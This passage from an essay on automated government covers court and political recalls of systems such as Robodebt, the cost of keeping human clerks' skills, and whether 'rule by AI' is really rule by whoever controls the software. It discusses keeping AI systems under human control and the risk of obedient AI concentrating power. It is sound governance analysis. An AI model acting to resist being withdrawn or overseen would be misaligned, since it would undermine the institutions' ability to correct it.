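The history of automated government gives some reason for confidence. Courts ended Robodebt and stopped Arkansas from using its home-care algorithm. The UK government abandoned its grading algorithm within days of a public outcry. There is less evidence that elections work as a check, but a newly elected Australian government set up the Royal Commission that exposed what officials had done in Robodebt.

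A machine is also easier to dismiss than a human rival. A dismissed general may still have loyal troops, and a dismissed minister may still have a party, but Diella has neither. Like other software, it has no legal claim to keep its authority, which depends entirely on people who can withdraw it. The Albanian court added that institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data.

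Rival institutions have their own reasons to make the lender act. An agency that has come to trust its software must still answer to auditors looking for waste, opposition parties looking for scandals, and lawyers looking for clients, all of whom gain by finding its mistakes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to extend this system of checks because they think some AI systems already function as "de facto centers of power". That may fairly describe the systems' influence, but an institution that a system heavily influences may still be able to switch it off, as several governments have done.

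These checks are less independent than they look if every institution relies on the same software. A court that reads only eCAT's explanation knows the case only through that explanation. If the agency, its auditor and the court all used one company's language model to summarise Keller's file, all three might overlook her sister's loan.

### Recall after the skills have gone

In each successful recall, the government had something to go back to. British teachers had already submitted their own grades. In Arkansas, nurses had set the hours of care until two years before the court's decision. Australia could end Robodebt's averaging simply by no longer raising the debts.

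Stopping a system that pays people is much harder. The South African department's lawyers told the appeal court that payments would stop if the department changed the checks, which made the agency's dependence on software an argument for keeping it. A judge may find a system unlawful and still hesitate to leave millions of people without money. The court can order an agency to decide claims properly, but that won't be enough if nobody there knows how.

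How long recovery takes depends on how many experienced people remain. Suppose Keller's agency must check 200,000 claims a year, and a full check takes half an hour. That is 100,000 hours, or about 63 full-time clerks. If each experienced clerk can train two newcomers a year, and those newcomers can train others the next year, an agency that kept ten clerks would have enough after two years, and one that kept a single clerk would have enough after four. An agency that kept nobody would need outside help to begin, and if other agencies had bought the same software, there might be nobody to ask.

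Maintaining the skill costs little by comparison. The agency could have clerks decide a random 5% of claims without seeing the software's answer. At half an hour each, these 10,000 claims would occupy about three full-time clerks. Their decisions would also give the agency an independent check on the software's accuracy. The difficulty is political, because the three salaries would look like waste in a year without scandals.

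### Who would be ruling?

Lazar is unsure whether a system itself holds power or only the people who control it do, and the difference matters in practice. Talbert cites a study estimating that releases fell by half when the US immigration enforcement agency ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment software could make. An immigrant might have blamed the software for a change that officials had made.

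The same is true of the AI systems with titles. Rama called Diella his daughter and said it was "very loyal" to its father. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reports that prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the agency behind Diella under house arrest, accusing them of steering contracts to favoured companies. These allegations concern people's conduct. In the Emirates, the country's leaders set the target for AI adoption and judge ministers by it.

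An institution can also fail all three tests while somebody else passes them. If Keller's agency cannot refuse, replace or correct its software, but the supplier can change the suspension threshold in an afternoon, the supplier's managers have the power. Calling this "rule by AI" would be misleading, and convenient for the managers. The term would make sense only if the supplier, the ministry and parliament had all lost control.

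Rule by a few people through AI they control may be a nearer danger than rule by AI itself, and it is not obviously milder. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems under their owners' control do not challenge authority out of personal conviction, the way officials sometimes do. A minister who wanted to cut off Keller's whole neighbourhood today would need hundreds of clerks to cooperate, and some of them might refuse or call a journalist. With obedient software, the minister would need only the person who can change the settings.
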